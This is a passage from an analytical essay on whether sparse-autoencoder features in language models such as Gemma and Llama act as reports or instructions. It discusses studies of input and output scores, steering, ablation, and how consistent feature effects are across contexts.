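The two descriptions might separate two kinds of feature if some features had only a clear input side and others only a clear output side. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) propose such a division in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They list the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list.

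In two sizes of Gemma-2, features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while features in the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored highly on both.

The division is useful for steering, or amplifying a feature to change what a model writes. Amplifying a feature with a high output score for "hair" made Gemma write fluently about a girl's messy hair. On a standard steering benchmark, removing features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the larger model, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues' headline figure of a two- to threefold improvement comes from comparing their results with lower scores in an earlier study. Liu and colleagues later outperformed this filter on 500 concepts by having a language model choose features using descriptions of both their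 inputs and their outputs, so knowing a feature's inputs may help even when the aim is to change the output.

Liu and Deng found a similar pattern from the weights alone. They compared each feature's W₁ weights with the vectors the model uses for input tokens, and its W₂ weights with those it uses for output tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features matched a coherent group of input tokens, but almost none did after the first third of the network. The share of features that matched output tokens rose from near zero to over 50% in the last layer. In Gemma-2, which uses the same vectors for input and output tokens, the two comparisons gave similar results.

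A feature with a low input score can still carry a lot of information about the input. Suppose a feature activates only on the word "tourism" and promotes only names of resorts. Its input score is 0 because it does not promote "tourism", yet anyone who sees the feature active can infer the input exactly. The score measures whether the words that activate a feature match the words it promotes, not how closely the feature depends on its input.

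Early features also have effects, but these pass through more of the network before they reach the output. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features in six models for ones tied to a single word and its variants. They then removed such features and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, the score fell significantly more than when they removed comparable features. In the Gemma models they compared by depth, removing late features usually changed the score far more than removing early ones, but removing early ones disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much.

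Some effects have no obvious description in words. Liu and Deng also studied attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between positions in a text. Some features change which positions a given position attends to, and others change how much attention a position receives. When Liu and Deng removed features of the first kind, the relevant attention changed by a median of at least 43 times as much as when they removed comparable features. One could translate a feature of the first kind as "look for a name" and one of the second kind as "here is a name". But the attention score is a product of a term from the attending position and a term from the position it attends to, so neither feature determines it alone.

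### Why two descriptions don't make two kinds of content

Every active feature has causes, and most have effects. If causes gave a feature indicative content and effects gave it imperative content, most features would have both kinds. The simplest definitions likewise gave the lanterns both kinds of content.

Descriptions of a feature by its inputs and by its outputs often differ, but that doesn't settle whether the feature is a report or an instruction. "The British are coming by land" and "prepare the land defences" also differ, although both describe the same lantern. Nor is the question settled when the descriptions match, as when a feature activates on words for masonry and promotes more words for masonry.

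Features without effects are not good examples of pure reports either. *From Correlation to Cause* found that the features most selective for an input were not those with the largest effects, and the 2026 study suggests that autoencoders may sometimes pick out information the network does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features most closely aligned with a probe for truth with those that affected whether a model answered "True" or "False". The two groups often differed, and the features aligned only with the probe mainly changed the probe's result. Such a feature may be a cue for the probe without being a signal to the rest of the network.

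An input description can also overstate the range of inputs that activate a feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether these activated the feature too. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts. People judged 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. A feature called "harmful requests" may therefore stay inactive for many harmful requests.

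### Is a likelier word an act?

Another problem with describing a feature by its outputs is that its content may still be indicative. A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, and its basic training teaches it to predict existing text. If a feature about tourism makes "Malibu" more likely, it may mean "the name of a resort probably comes next", which is indicative because it is a prediction about the text.

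The eligibility feature looks more like an instruction because it promotes "apply" and "file". But texts about who is eligible for a programme often go on to explain how to apply, so a model that only predicts text could promote these words because they are likely to come next. Many of the effects that Arad and colleagues describe have the same explanation. A feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and strongly amplifying a feature for "primary" made it repeat "school", as if the amplification had falsely indicated that the model had just read "primary".

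A predicted token becomes an act when a program selects it and adds it to the text. The same model can also calculate the probability of each token in a text that somebody else wrote, when no program is selecting tokens. The feature and its effect on the probabilities may be identical in both cases, so describing the feature by its outputs is not enough to determine whether it is a prediction or an instruction.

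Research on model preferences faces a related difficulty. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* looks for evaluations inside Gemma-3-27B, but notes that a probe could predict the model's preferences just from how it represents the tasks.

### Whether the effect stays the same

Better evidence would come from changing one feature in many contexts and comparing the effects. If the effect is always the same, that favours a directive reading, because the rest of the network responds the same way whatever other information it has. An effect that depends on which other features are active favours a descriptive reading, because later layers combine the feature with something else, as Revere combined the route with his task. This is an inference from the signaling games. Researchers have measured how consistent the effects are, but they did so to learn how reliable features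 are for steering, not to test for indicative or imperative content.

They represent each effect as a list, Δ, of the changes in every token's score. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, calculate the average similarity between the effects in different contexts:

C = [1 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ),

where n is the number of contexts and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different contexts. The cosine is 1 if two effects have the same direction and −1 if they are opposite. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, instead compares each effect with the average effect, and calculates one version that keeps minus signs and one that ignores them.

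To see how the measures would distinguish the two readings, suppose a network has to output "road" or "shore" for Revere, and a researcher tests two of its features in eight contexts. Revere has to meet the British in six contexts and avoid them in the other two. One feature indicates that the British are coming by land, so it promotes "road" in the first six contexts and "shore" in the other two. The other feature directly indicates that the road is the right place to go, and it promotes "road" in all eight. All the effects are equally strong.

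| Feature | Hoang and colleagues' C | Duan's stability, with signs | Duan's stability, without signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the route | 0.14 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Names the place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Duan mainly uses the version without signs to select features for steering. That version would not capture the difference here, because it counts promoting "road" and promoting "shore" as the same kind of effect.

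Hoang and colleagues removed features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using three autoencoders with about 65,000 features each. Some features were involved in recalling which country a city is in, and the researchers call these value-like because they concern a fixed piece of information. Others were active in tasks where the answer depended on the prompt, such as copying the word that had followed an earlier sequence. The researchers call these pointer-like because the operation stays the same while the words it applies to change. The table combines the results for all three autoencoders and leaves out value-like features with too few measurable effects.

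| Pattern of effects across contexts | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 | 3 |
| One line, in both directions | 14 | 0 |
| Several separate directions | 12 | 0 |
| Other low-dimensional pattern | 2,032 | 3 |
| Diffuse or no supported pattern | 8,549 | 233 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

(The pointer-like total counts a feature again if it was active in more than one task.)

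Almost none of these features had a constant effect, so a simple application of the test would count almost none of them as directives. The pointer-like features still affected the model's performance. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of them together, accuracy on one task fell from 100% to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% after removing similar sets of other features.

### What else could make an effect constant or variable

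The copying features show why the simple application goes wrong. A feature that meant "copy the word that came next last time" would be a directive, but it would promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its effect would vary if the researcher compared the tokens it promotes, even though it performs the same operation each time. The order "avoid them" raised the same difficulty.

A constant effect can also be misleading. A report will always have the same effect if the contexts never require different responses, so the researcher has to vary the other relevant information. Even a report may have a nearly constant effect on the output near the end of a network, because few layers remain to combine it with anything else. Hoang and colleagues avoid this confound of depth by studying a single layer, but their results may not hold at other depths or in other models.

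The results also depend on the autoencoder. If it merges two unrelated directives into one feature, that feature's effects will vary even though nothing combines it with other information. If it splits one report into a separate feature for each context, each feature may have a constant effect. In Hoang and colleagues' study, the share of value-like features with some low-dimensional pattern ranged from 14% to 36% depending on the autoencoder.

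Other parts of the network may also make up for a missing feature. Cho and colleagues removed a word's feature and checked how far the word fell in the model's predictions at the same layer. In Gemma-3-1B, the word stayed close to its original rank for 91% of features from one family of autoencoders but only 68% from another. The figures for a third family were 96% to 98%, but on different models. An effect that is strong in one context and absent in another may therefore reflect how much the rest of the network compensates for the feature, not what the feature means.

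The strength of the effect also matters, because small variations easily swamp weak ones. Amplifying a feature where it would normally be inactive can also produce activations unlike any the model usually has. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models and found that a feature's weights and usual activity helped predict how stable its effects would be. In three of the models, this still held after allowing for the size of the effect and how strongly the feature normally activates, but the evidence was weaker in Gemma-2-2B.

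A more direct experiment would keep one feature fixed and switch another on or off. For instance, a researcher could keep the tourism feature fixed and add a feature for Italy, then replace it with one for Hawaii. The researcher would have to subtract what the Italy and Hawaii features promote on their own. If the tourism feature still promoted "Puglia" in the first case and "Kauai" in the second, the network would be combining the features in a way that makes sense if the tourism feature indicates that the text is about holidays. If the effect changed in a way that didn't fit the added information, the evidence would be weaker, because almost any disturbance can change a network's output.

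If the tourism feature made the same resort names more likely in every case, its output could still be a constant prediction. A model that books holidays would allow a clearer test, because the researcher could measure which booking it makes instead of which words become more likely.
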